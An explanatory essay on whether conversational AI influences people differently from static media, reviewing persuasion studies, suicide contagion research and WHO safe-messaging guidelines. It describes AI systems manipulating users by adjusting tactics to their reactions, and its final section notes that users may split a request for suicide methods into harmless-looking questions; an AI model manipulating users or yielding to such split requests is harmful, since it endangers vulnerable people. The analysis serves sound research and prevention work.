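# Interactivity and AI influence: how conversation differs from static media

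## What interactivity means, and the claim made for it

A leaflet and a chatbot can both make the case to a reader for taking the bus instead of driving. The leaflet gives the same five reasons, including the money saved, in the same order to every reader. The chatbot, which runs on a large language model (software that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it), can start with those five reasons. But if the reader types that the last bus leaves before their night shift ends, the chatbot can drop the savings and talk about night buses. If the reader then objects that the night bus feels unsafe, the chatbot can respond to that too.

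Interactivity means that each reply depends on what the other party has said before. A leaflet, newspaper report or film is a static message because its makers settle the content in advance, and nothing the reader or viewer says or does will change it.

Static messages can do serious harm. The best-known example is suicide contagion, a rise in suicides after the press reports one or a film portrays one. Editors and health bodies have written guidelines to reduce it. Chatbots reply to their users, which raises the question of whether interactivity changes the amount or type of harm that influence can do, and so how far the lessons of older media still apply.

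### Rafaeli's definition

In 1988 the communication scholar Sheizaf Rafaeli complained that interactivity was a popular word but "an underdefined concept", and proposed a definition. As quoted in InterPARES's *Glossary definition(s) for: interactivity*, it says that an exchange is interactive to the extent that a third or later message depends on how far "previous exchanges referred to even earlier transmissions". Jensen's review of rival definitions, *‘Interactivity’*, describes this as three levels, which are easier to follow if the messages are numbered m1, m2, m3 and so on.

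Two-way communication requires only that both sides send messages, as when a bus company prints reply cards but never reads the replies. In reactive communication, the third message responds to the second. In full interactivity, the third message also takes into account how the second answered the first, and later messages draw on the whole sequence. A chatbot that answers the complaint about the night shift with a stock paragraph on night buses is reactive. If it also remembers that the reader turned down car-sharing as too expensive, and so does not suggest a taxi, the exchange is interactive in Rafaeli's full sense.

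On this account, interactivity is a property of an exchange and comes in degrees. Letters between two people can be highly interactive. Rafaeli and Ariel, in *Assessing interactivity in computer-mediated research*, state that interactivity is not unique to computers, and a chatbot that loses track of the conversation is less interactive than a good correspondent. Some scholars define the term more strictly. Quiring and Schweiger (2008), in *Interactivity*, held that a machine cannot exchange meaning with a person, so someone typing to a program really receives meaning from its developers. They may be right, but Rafaeli's definition only requires later messages to depend on earlier ones, and a language model's replies do.

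Personalisation is different from interactivity. Jensen sets out a scheme by Bordewijk and Kaam that sorts media by who produces the information and who controls its distribution. In one of their patterns, registration, an organisation collects and uses data about its users. With this data, a firm can write a very personal letter to somebody who has never contacted it. Choice of content, which they call consultation, is different from both because the user picks from material the provider has written in advance.

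Users do not always feel the difference. Sundar, Bellur and colleagues, in *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, describe an earlier experiment with three versions of a political candidate's website. The text was identical, but it was either on one scrolling page or behind one or two layers of links. The extra clicking made the site seem more interactive, even though nobody was answering the readers. Sundar and colleagues accept this as a form of interactivity, since what appears depends on the last click, but they rank it below dialogue.

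A human-like tone does not make an exchange interactive either. Sundar and colleagues also had 110 people try five versions of a film-search site. Some versions displayed the user's past searches, and others offered a live chat. People perceived the chat as more interactive, but it did little to strengthen their sense that the site's output depended on what they had typed. This is weak evidence, with about twenty people per version, but it suggests that something can look like a conversation without seeming more responsive.

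### What a conversation bundles together

A chat with an AI system differs from a leaflet in much besides interactivity, and most of what it brings is available elsewhere.

Tailoring means fitting content to one person, as a fundraising letter does when it mentions the recipient's town and last donation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had language models write texts on ten divisive issues, from the future of the penny to the size of the US Supreme Court. The models fitted each text to the individual reader's profile, but the readers could not reply.

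Static media can also offer rebuttal, or answers to objections, for example in a page of frequently asked questions. Such a page only covers objections its author foresaw, and the reader has to find the right entry. These limits matter less when people's objections are predictable, and on many subjects they are fairly predictable.

Another factor is how much information a conversation contains. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. In the standard version of their first study, the AI's side contained about 1,200 words and 26 factual claims per conversation, which is a lot for a leaflet but very little for a book. The number of checkable claims in a conversation is called its claim density.

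A conversation also makes the person write, and putting a belief into words may expose gaps in it. But a questionnaire or a diary requires the same effort, and the participants in those experiments had already described their theory and the evidence for it before the AI wrote anything.

People can feel they have a relationship with someone without any dialogue. In 1956, Horton and Wohl described how close-ups, direct address and small talk gave television viewers a sense of intimacy with presenters who could not see or hear them. They called this para-social interaction. Quiring and Schweiger do not count it as interactivity, and on Rafaeli's definition they are right, because nothing the viewer does reaches the presenter. Repeated contact does not require dialogue either, since newspapers reach their subscribers regularly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) lists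 whether repeated conversations with an AI have a cumulative effect among the questions for future experiments.

Recommendation feeds are hard to classify because they have some of the responsiveness that people attribute to conversation but are not conversations. Each video is a static message, but the choice of the next one depends on how long the viewer watched the last. Over months, the feed adapts to the viewer even though the viewer says nothing to it.

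Without all this, interactivity means only replying to the point a person has just made, in a way shaped by the earlier conversation. This is the only part that static messages lack by definition.

### The argument

The case for treating AI influence as something new appears in a strong form in Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, a chapter on technology that blends computer-generated objects and people into a user's real surroundings. Rosenberg compares a persuasive AI system with a thermostat. It exerts influence on a person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats until it reaches its target. Conversational agents therefore pose risks that "have not been faced in traditional forms of targeted media". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

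1. Static messages can do harm, but they say the same thing to everyone.
2. Conversation has properties that static messages lack.
3. Those properties raise the effect of each contact, or create new kinds of harm.
4. So evidence, guidelines and tests made for static messages misjudge AI.

Research on suicide contagion makes it hard to believe that the harms people blame on newspapers and films are coincidence, which supports the first half of the opening premise. The other half, that static media give everyone the same message, is weaker, because direct mail varies by recipient, as did the texts written by Dalmiere and colleagues' models. If such targeted material is the chatbot's real rival, the chatbot should be compared with that rather than with a uniform leaflet.

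The claim that conversation has properties static messages lack is true of responsiveness by definition, though it would be false in practice if chatbots ignored what people told them and recited a script. For tailoring, rebuttal and the other properties, conversation and static messages differ in degree.

This makes the argument depend almost entirely on the third premise, the step from having these properties to doing more damage with them. Because the premise contains an "or", it fails only if a static message with the same content influences people as much as a conversation does and conversations cause no harm that static messages don't already cause. People had a similar dispute about video games, where the player acts rather than only watching.

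Rosenberg supports the step mostly by appealing to salespeople's experience that talking to a customer works better than handing over a brochure. That may well be true of sales, but it doesn't show which part of the talking makes the difference. Some of the dangers Rosenberg lists, such as a barrage of facts that nobody can check in time or deference to a supposed expert, don't require dialogue. Thermostat-like adjustment to a person's reactions doesn't require it either. In Rosenberg's main example, augmented-reality glasses show a man in a coffeehouse a simulated couple at the next table. The couple praise their new car and change the subject according to his pupils and smile, though he never speaks to them.

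The conclusion could also be false even if every premise is true. Harm across a population depends on how many people a message reaches and how much it affects each of them, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that for digital content, reach varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure. A weak advertisement that everyone sees may therefore do more harm than a very persuasive chatbot that few people talk to. Some of the older evidence might also apply to chatbots. If conversations influence people mainly through the facts they deliver, then advice to reporters about which facts to leave out would suit chatbots too.

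### The measures

Experiments on persuasion often ask people to rate how strongly they believe something, from 0 to 100, before and after an attempt to persuade them. In Costello and colleagues' second study, average belief in the chosen conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, after a conversation with the AI. The AI didn't cause all of this drop, because the study admitted only people who had rated their belief at 50 or higher, and people selected for a high score tend to score a bit lower next time regardless. A control group therefore chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, and their belief fell by 1.4 points. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, about 13 points. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies made public up to October 2025, cites a large experiment in which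 a single static message from a language model shifted attitudes to policies by about 6 points relative to controls. The two experiments covered different topics, so comparing their results tells us little about the effect of conversation.

Cohen's d divides a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The result depends on which standard deviation researchers use. In Costello and colleagues' first study, belief fell by 10.9 points, and the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing by the average of the two gives the published d of 0.54, while dividing by the earlier one alone would give 0.70.

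For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Dalmiere and colleagues planned their study around an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2 per cent higher odds of persuading than a human without that information, an odds ratio of 1.812. Dalmiere and colleagues call this an increase in probability, which is a common slip. An odds ratio of 1.812 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 64 per cent, and a probability of 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. Dalmiere and colleagues convert the odds ratio to Cohen's d with the formula d = ln(OR) × √3/π, which gives 0.594 × 0.551, or 0.33.

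A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of its 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools comparisons of language models with human persuaders, compared eight results from one-shot messages with four from interactive set-ups. The one-shot messages did worse by 0.048, with an interval from −0.200 to 0.101. Because the interval includes zero, the data do not show whether interaction makes a difference. They are compatible with anything from an advantage of 0.2 for conversation to a disadvantage of 0.1, and a more precise estimate would be unlikely from only twelve results.

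### Why comparing a chat with a text is not enough

More results would narrow that interval but wouldn't identify the cause of any difference. When two groups differ in several ways at once, nobody can tell which difference produced the outcome, a problem statisticians call confounding. A chat and a text may differ in length, tailoring and the number of objections they answer. Noels and colleagues add the choice of model, its instructions and whether people know that an AI wrote the words. If the chat has a larger effect, any of these could be the reason. If the two effects are equal, a benefit from responsiveness may have offset a drawback of the chat, such as a rambling presentation.

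The obvious remedy is to hold the content constant. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game built on the same five arguments and five facts, for recycling or for public transport. In the chat and the game, the button that ended the session stayed inactive until all five facts had appeared. People in the chat condition rated the experience best and thought the topic was more important afterwards.

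This rules out the explanation that the chatbot had better facts, but other explanations remain possible. One participant learned that commuters save over $10,000 a year by using public transport, and the chatbot asked what they would do with the money. The participant said they would buy a new laptop and a new phone. An essay reader sees the same figure but doesn't imagine spending the money, or at least doesn't write down how they would spend it. Answering that question might be what persuades people, and a printed worksheet could ask it too.

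Costello and colleagues instead removed the back-and-forth. Some of their participants received a single tailored message, which had most of the effect of a full dialogue. But the AI wrote that message after the participant had explained the belief and the reasons for it, so it was not strictly static and counts as a reactive reply on Rafaeli's scale. The comparison therefore shows what further turns add to a first reply, but not what a reply adds over a static message such as a leaflet.

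In the same study, 5.1 per cent of people assigned to the full dialogue dropped out before the final rating, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who got the single message. If the AI was failing to convince the people who left, the dialogue would look more effective than it was. Costello and colleagues checked for this by assuming that the dropouts' beliefs had not changed, and the dialogue still reduced belief by about 12.5 points relative to the control group.

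## Suicide contagion: what fixed media have been shown to do

The hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) kills himself after the woman he loves rejects him, and stories of young men doing the same soon spread across Europe. Some countries banned the book. The evidence was anecdotal, and in 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation was too rare to change a society's suicide rate, so there was no point in stopping newspapers from reporting suicides. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) dates the first real evidence against this view to 1974, when the American sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after the *New York Times* ran stories about them. Phillips named this rise the Werther effect.

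If static media such as a novel or a front page can lead to deaths without interactivity, the question about AI is what conversation adds.

### Estimating how many people would have died anyway

Researchers cannot randomly assign which people in a country hear about a suicide, so they count the deaths after a report and compare them with an estimate of how many there would have been without it. Many of the disagreements in this field are about that estimate.

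The simplest baseline is the number of suicides just before the report. *The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013) used this baseline for two deaths in South Korea. There were 872 suicides in the three weeks before a popular actress died in October 2008 and 1,415 in the three weeks after, a rise of 62 per cent. When a former president died in May 2009, the count rose from 1,179 to 1,236, an increase of 5 per cent that could easily be chance. But the weeks before the president's death already had about a third more suicides than the weeks before the actress's, so they were a poor baseline. Kim and colleagues then used three years of data as the baseline and adjusted for season, weather and unemployment. On that comparison, suicides were 28 per cent above normal in the first week after the president's death and stayed significantly high for four weeks.

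Interrupted time series analysis is a more systematic version of the same idea. Researchers fit a model to years of monthly, weekly or daily counts that captures the long-term trend, the seasonal cycle and the similarity between neighbouring counts. They then project the model past the date of the report and check whether the real counts fall outside the projected range.

Phillips used a cruder method, averaging the suicide counts for the same month in the year before and the year after. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) compared the two methods for August 2014, when Williams, an actor and comedian, died by suicide. Phillips's method gives an expected 3,746 suicides in the US for that month, and the time-series model gives 3,586. There were 4,003, so the excess is 257 by Phillips's method and 417 by the model.

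Researchers can also compare suicides by method and group. If a report contributes to suicides, those by the method it mentioned should rise more than others, as should those among people who resemble the person in the story. A recession might push up suicides in the same month, but it wouldn't obviously raise suicides by one method more than another.

### The pooled estimates

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, reviewed 31 studies of reports on real suicides and based their main results on the 20 they judged less prone to bias. Suicides in the whole population rose by 13 per cent (confidence interval 8 to 18) after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, across 14 studies that typically followed the population for four weeks. Where reports gave the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30 per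 cent (confidence interval 18 to 44) across 11 studies.

The 13 per cent therefore applies to reporting on celebrity suicides, not to suicide reporting in general. For reporting of all kinds, five studies together gave a rise of 0.2 per cent for each additional article, mostly over the next day. The interval ran from −0.3 to 0.8, which is compatible with no effect. If the effects of articles multiply, twenty extra articles would mean a rise of about 4 per cent, with an interval from a fall of 6 per cent to a rise of 17. General coverage also includes stories of people who got through a crisis, which may prevent suicides (the Papageno effect). The five studies are too imprecise to show whether ordinary reporting is harmful or harmless.

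The effect of a celebrity's death also varies a lot. Suicides rose by 17 per cent in studies of entertainers and by 8 per cent in studies of other celebrities. The studies included some regional politicians whom most of the public had never heard of, which may lower the average.

Publication bias may inflate the estimate. If journals prefer studies that find a rise, studies that found none will be missing from the literature. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues saw signs of such a gap in the celebrity studies. The estimate fell to 10 per cent when they added the weaker studies and, separately, when they kept only one of the three studies about Robin Williams. Neither check accounts for unpublished studies, so the true average may be lower still. The results for the reported method showed no clear sign of the same gap, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to selective publishing.

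### After Robin Williams's death

Fink and colleagues fitted their model to US suicides from 1999 to July 2014. It predicted 16,849 suicides from August to December 2014, but there were 18,690, an excess of 1,841. They call this a rise of 9.85 per cent, but they divided the excess by the actual number of deaths. Dividing by the expected number, as is usual, gives 10.9 per cent. As a check, they ran the same model for the last five months of 2013, when there was no such event, and it predicted the real counts well.

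Suicides by the method Williams used rose by 32 per cent, while suicides by all other methods together rose by 3 per cent. A general worsening of the nation's mental health would not produce that pattern. A change of method among people who would have died by suicide anyway would not produce it either, because suicides by other methods would then have fallen.

The length of the rise is harder to explain, because most researchers assume that contagion lasts about four weeks, yet monthly counts stayed near the top of the forecast range throughout 2015. There was no later dip, as there should have been if the coverage had only hastened deaths that were about to happen. Another cause that began raising suicides in the second half of 2014 would look much the same in the data and may account for part of the 1,841.

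Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, applied a very similar model to the same five months and found no significant rise. They expected 1,949 suicides and there were 2,051. Studies in the US, Canada and Australia had found rises of about 10 per cent. Pitman and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, but have no direct evidence for any of them. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where *Mrs Doubtfire* earned $0.55 per head, compared with $0.84 in the US and Canada. British services for middle-aged men in crisis may be better. The British press may also have been more restrained, although other journalists criticised its coverage harshly at the time.

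Another possible explanation is that there were too few suicides to detect an effect. The observed count was 5 per cent above the expected one. With only about 400 suicides a month, the forecast range for October ran from 355 to 435, or 10 per cent either side of the middle, so a real rise of 5 per cent could easily go undetected. The model may also have fitted poorly. Pitman and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001 on a test for patterns left in the model's errors. They take this as reassuring, but unless it is a misprint, a value that low normally means that a pattern remains. Their result is compatible with either no effect in Britain or one about half the size of the American effect.

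### Daily counts in South Korea

In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) studied 13 celebrity suicides that had each produced more than 300 online news articles. They used daily suicide counts, covering 189,985 deaths between 2005 and 2018. Monthly counts can't separate the effect of a celebrity's death from the effects of other events that month.

The number of suicides was normal in the ten days before these deaths and 16.4 per cent above normal on the day after. Ha and Yang put the 16.4 per cent figure in their summary, but it is only weakly significant by itself (p < 0.1). The evidence is much stronger for the average increase over the first ten days, which was 19.3 per cent. Korea had about 37 suicides a day at the time, so this increase amounts to roughly seven additional deaths daily. Suicides rose by 34 per cent among people aged 10 to 29 but did not rise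 among people over 70.

Grief could also explain these findings, since fans might despair after the death of a celebrity they loved, whatever the cause. Ha and Yang therefore looked at ten celebrities who died of illness or in accidents, and found that suicides did not rise after their deaths. The comparison isn't perfect, because the ten included two politicians in their eighties and a businessman in his seventies, whose deaths probably shocked fewer young people. But the other seven were entertainers, and their deaths should have produced at least some rise if grief were enough.

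Ha and Yang also reran their analysis as if the 13 suicides had happened 30, 60 or 90 days later than they did, and the effect disappeared. With the actual dates, leaving out any one of the 13 changed the effect little.

### Why a report might lead to deaths

Identification is the most common explanation for suicide contagion. A reader who sees themselves in the person who died, or who admired them, may take their death as an example to follow. In Korea, both men and women reacted more strongly to the suicide of a celebrity of their own sex, and the difference was larger for women. The American data fit this explanation less well. Williams was 63, but by Fink and colleagues' counts suicides rose by about 15 per cent among people aged 30 to 44 and by only 9 per cent among those over 60. Admiration may matter more than similarity in age.

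According to social learning theory, people learn much of their behaviour by watching others, so a report may lead somebody in a crisis to see suicide as a way to deal with problems like theirs. Normalisation is a related idea, but it doesn't require a particular person to imitate. If the media cover suicide often enough, it may come to seem an ordinary response to hardship. This would explain why Ha and Yang found larger effects for the deaths that received more than 1,200 articles. But more famous people get more articles, so the larger effects could be due to their fame instead.

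Reports can also supply information about a method, or remind people of one they already know. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) cites research on copycat crime by the criminologist Ray Surette, who concluded that offenders take instructions from the media more than they take motives. The large rises in deaths by the reported method suggest that something similar happens with suicide. Information about methods is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because total suicides rise as well. It could still contribute to that rise if it turns a vague intention into a plan.

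Press coverage of Robin Williams' suicide offers a rough test of how much details about the method matter. Carmichael and Whitley (2019), in *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States*, read 63 articles from ten American newspapers and found that 46 per cent described the method in detail. In Canadian newspapers the figure was 24 per cent, yet suicides rose by about 10 per cent in both countries. Canadians can also read American news, which weakens the test, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that newspaper detail explains most of the rise.

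### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

The evidence on fiction is weaker. Domaradzki cites an analysis in which studies of real suicides were about four times as likely to find a copycat effect as studies of fictional ones. Some of the better evidence comes from a German television series about the suicide of a 19-year-old. Suicides rose after the first broadcast and again when the series was repeated years later. The repeat is about as close as this field gets to rerunning an experiment with identical content.

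The best-known and most disputed case is the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, in which a teenage girl kills herself and leaves tapes for the people she blames. Netflix released all 13 episodes on 31 March 2017. *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) found that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was 28.9 per cent higher that April than trend and season would predict, and estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. The suicide rate among adults did not rise significantly. Homicides didn't rise either, which counts against a wider social upheaval as the cause.

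Two findings did not fit the idea that the series caused the rise. Bridge and colleagues had predicted that girls would be affected most, but the rise was significant only among boys. The rate was also already above the forecast in March, when the series was available for only one day.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, addressed these problems. Suicides among American males aged 15 to 19 had risen by 20 per cent between 2016 and 2017, which is too much to blame on one television series. If a forecast missed this acceleration, part of the rise would wrongly appear to be an effect of the Netflix series. Romer removed the long-term trend, allowing it to curve, and then removed the influence of each month on the next. The April rise among boys remained, but it was no larger than the rise in March. Girls showed a small rise only in April, and it was not statistically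 significant. Romer thought the rise among girls was the more plausible sign of contagion, and suggested that the series might have harmed some girls and helped others.

In *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied that their models had included both trend and season, while Romer's ignored season. They added that Netflix had been showing trailers throughout March. They also pointed out that Romer had reproduced their main result, the April rise among boys, and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer answered that their forecasting model assumed a straight-line trend and so underestimated a curved one. Romer also replied that Twitter discussion of the series and Google searches about suicide had increased only in April, and thought it far-fetched that trailers could do as much harm as the series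 itself.

Other work hasn't settled the matter. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, also found a rise confined to young people, with signs that it was larger among young women. But both teams used American death statistics for the same months, so anything else that affected suicides that spring would mislead them both. In AFP's report *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), Netflix noted that suicides among girls had also jumped in November 2016 and March 2017, before the release. Later analysis of weekly counts, which can separate March from April more cleanly, found no effect among boys after correcting for season and trend.

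Unless trailers can be as harmful as 13 hours of drama, the March rise means something else was raising suicides among boys that spring, and it probably didn't stop on the day of the release. The figure of 195 deaths is therefore unreliable. The counts for girls are too small and erratic to tell whether the release had an effect. These problems don't affect the evidence on celebrity deaths, which comes from other countries, other years and many separate events.

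### Whether the people who died had seen the report

All of these studies use population data, so they can't show that the people who died had read or watched anything. In principle, suicides could have risen only among people who missed the news. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that studies of this type cannot prove causation.

The best evidence against another cause is how closely the deaths match the reports. In Korea, suicides rose within days after news of a celebrity's suicide and not before it, rose most for the reported method, and didn't rise when a celebrity died of something else. Any other cause would have to produce this same pattern on many separate occasions.

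Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also cite smaller studies of individuals, in which media stories and films about suicide worsened people's mood and suicidal thoughts, especially among those who had considered suicide before. Domaradzki describes research on an episode of a British hospital drama. In the week after the broadcast, hospitals saw 17 per cent more cases of the type of self-harm it had shown, and a fifth of the patients said that the programme had influenced their decision. People aren't always right about why they did something, and these patients had survived, so they may differ from people who die by suicide. But their answers link seeing the programme to self-harm in particular people, which national statistics do not.

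### A small effect on many people

Suppose that in a country of 30 million people, 500 die by suicide in a normal month, and that everyone there hears about a celebrity's suicide. A rise of 13 per cent would mean 65 more deaths that month, or about two per million people (one in 460,000). This is close to an earlier pooled estimate, cited by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, of 2.6 additional suicides per million in the month after such reports.

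Some people are more at risk than others. In an American survey, 4 per cent of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If the whole effect fell on a group of that size, the 65 deaths would come from 1.2 million people, and the news would have caused the death of about one in 18,000 of them.

An experiment could not detect an effect this small. If researchers showed the coverage to 10,000 members of the public, they should expect 0.02 additional deaths. The harm is large only because the media reach so many people, and researchers can detect it only because everyone hears the news at about the same time, so the deaths fall within a few weeks. If a chatbot had the same effect on the same 30 million people, but in private conversations spread over a year, it would also cause 65 deaths. That would add five or six deaths a month to the usual 500, too few to detect in monthly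 counts.

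## Safe-messaging guidelines and how far they fit a conversation

If reports of suicide can lead to more deaths, the media can reduce the harm by changing what they publish, and safe-messaging guidelines describe how. The World Health Organization (WHO) first issued the international set in 2000. The current edition, WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), lists six things for reporters and editors to do and eight to avoid.

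Some of the rules keep dangerous information and images from people who might act on them. Reporters should not describe the method, name the location or show footage of the scene. WHO worries most about the method, because a vulnerable reader may copy it, and an unusual method can spread quickly once the press describes it. Readers may also remember a picture and act on it later, during a personal crisis.

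Other rules limit how much attention a death receives, since imitation is more likely after prominent or repeated coverage. Under these rules, editors should keep the story off the front page, avoid repeating it unnecessarily and leave the word "suicide" out of the headline. Coverage of celebrity suicides needs particular care because glorifying the person may suggest that society honours the way they died.

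The rules on wording aim to keep readers from identifying with the person who died and from seeing suicide as normal. If a report blames a suicide on a break-up, readers going through one may see themselves in the person who died. The explanation is also wrong, because suicide always has several causes. WHO prefers "increasing suicide rates" to "suicide epidemic", and rejects "successful suicide" because it implies that death was a good outcome. The rules also tell reporters not to quote suicide notes, because doing so can make a death seem romantic.

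WHO also wants reporters to say where to find help, give accurate facts about suicide and tell stories of people who coped with suicidal thoughts. Such stories may produce the Papageno effect, named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to kill himself because he fears he has lost the woman he loves. Three boys talk him out of it by reminding him of other options. Research on the effect mostly concerns stories to which the audience cannot reply.

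### Scoring a news story

The American *Recommendations for Reporting on Suicide* contain much the same advice. *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* (Sorensen, Lien and colleagues, 2022) turns them into a scale with ten criteria, including details of the method, visual content, glamorisation and information about help. An article gets 2 points on a criterion for full compliance, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none. Its overall score is the percentage of available points it receives. Many earlier studies recorded only whether a feature was present, so a passing mention of a method counted the same as a graphic description.

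Sorensen and colleagues scored 220 American articles from June 2018, when the fashion designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain died by suicide three days apart. The average score was 75 per cent. Articles did best at avoiding glamorisation and worst at including information about help.

Two raters scored each article and agreed on 81 per cent of ratings. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.94 for details of the method but only 0.17 for glamorisation. The glamorisation figure is low partly because almost every article scored well, which makes chance agreement likely. Still, raters can agree more easily on whether an article describes a method than on its tone.

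All ten criteria count equally. An article that gives full details of a method and is otherwise perfect scores 90 per cent, while one with minor faults on five criteria scores 75. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting the criteria by risk. Until someone does, a story with a high score mostly follows the recommendations but may still be unsafe.

### Whether the guidelines prevent suicides

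The best-known evidence comes from the Vienna subway, where suicides rose sharply from 1984 and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention gave the press reporting guidelines. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*, found that subway suicides fell by 75 per cent in the second half of that year and stayed low for five years. Belur, Sherry and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, report a fall from 19 suicides to 3 and do not regard the cause as confirmed.

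The numbers are small, and the guidelines came after a sharp rise, so some fall was likely anyway. Five years of low numbers are harder to explain as chance. But the talks with the press ended in an agreement not to report cases at all, so Vienna is better evidence for not reporting cases than for reporting them carefully. Domaradzki found that only four of 108 papers reported a protective effect, and these concerned newspaper strikes as well as new guidelines.

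A later analysis estimated that Austria as a whole had 81 fewer suicides per year after the guidelines (confidence interval 13 to 149). The fall was largest where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This pattern makes a national cause, such as an improving economy, less likely, though regions can differ in other ways.

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After the release of guidelines, articles were 33 per cent more likely to leave out the suicide method (interval 15 to 53). If 60 per cent of articles had left it out before, about 80 per cent would do so afterwards. Articles were also 56 per cent more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention. Most other estimated changes were also improvements, but they were uncertain.

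All 15 studies compared reporting or suicides before and after the guidelines, so other changes in journalism could account for some of the improvement. In one South Korean study, nine years separated the two sets of articles. Only three studies counted suicides, and Scotti Requena and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them. Guidelines probably make reporting more careful, but there is much less evidence that they save lives. The rule on methods has separate support, because suicides by a reported method rise more than suicides by other methods.

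### Recovery stories and helpline numbers

The term "Papageno effect" comes from *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010). The paper analysed 497 articles on suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers over six months. For each article, it compared suicide rates in the area where the newspaper had most of its readers, using the week from publication and the week that began 14 days before publication.

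About 9 per cent of the articles described people who had got through a crisis without attempting suicide. The weekly suicide rate fell by an average of 0.08 per 100,000 people after these articles, while it rose slightly after the articles as a whole. But Austria's weekly rate was only about 0.3 per 100,000 at the time, so the fall was about a quarter, which is too much to credit to a single newspaper article.

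The statistics also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Articles published on the same day in the same area shared one suicide figure, so the 497 articles were not independent observations. The study tested about 45 features of the articles, of which around two would look significant by chance alone.

Some results went against the guidelines. Suicides rose after articles that gave contact details for a support service, although the link was no longer significant after adjustment for other features. The contact details often appeared in articles that quoted experts, some of which also warned that social problems were getting worse, so the details themselves may have had nothing to do with the rise. Step-by-step descriptions of a method, which guidelines firmly oppose, showed no significant link to suicides.

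Randomised trials avoid many of these problems. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled trials that assigned people either a recovery story or similar material unrelated to suicide. In six trials with 569 vulnerable people, those who got the story had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. The standardised difference was 0.22 (interval 0.04 to 0.39), which means about 59 per cent of the story group would score better than the average person in the control group. Four trials measured willingness to seek help and together found no clear effect. The follow-up lasted four weeks at most, and the trials were far too small to measure deaths.

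The best evidence on deaths comes from a study of a song that the American rapper Logic named after the national suicide helpline's number. In the song, a caller who does not want to live phones the helpline and finds reasons to go on. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic’s hip hop song “1-800-273-8255”*, studied the 34 days when the song got the most attention, after its release and two televised awards shows. The helpline received 9,915 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9 per cent, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5 per cent (interval 0.8 to 10.1).

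The rise in calls is convincing because it followed each of the three events. The fall in suicides is less certain because it was significant only when the researchers combined the three events, as planned, and it lost significance when they added two smaller peaks in attention. The song told a recovery story and gave a helpline number, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

### Applying the rules to a chatbot

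WHO wrote its guidelines for people who publish finished work to an audience they don't know, usually after an editor has checked it. A chatbot replies to one person, can ask that person questions and usually has no human editor. WHO advises news sites to turn off comments on stories about a particular suicide, or at least to monitor them. A newspaper can still publish the story without comments, but a chatbot can't remove interactivity because its replies are part of a conversation.

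When a user asks about a celebrity's suicide, the chatbot does much the same job as a newspaper, so the reporting rules apply almost unchanged. They apply less well when users talk about themselves.

The ban on describing methods also applies in conversation, where it matters more. Newspaper readers may come across a method by accident, but a chatbot user may have asked for it and can ask again for anything the first answer left out. The user can also split the request into several harmless-looking questions, so the chatbot has to consider its answers together. The same applies to questions about locations.

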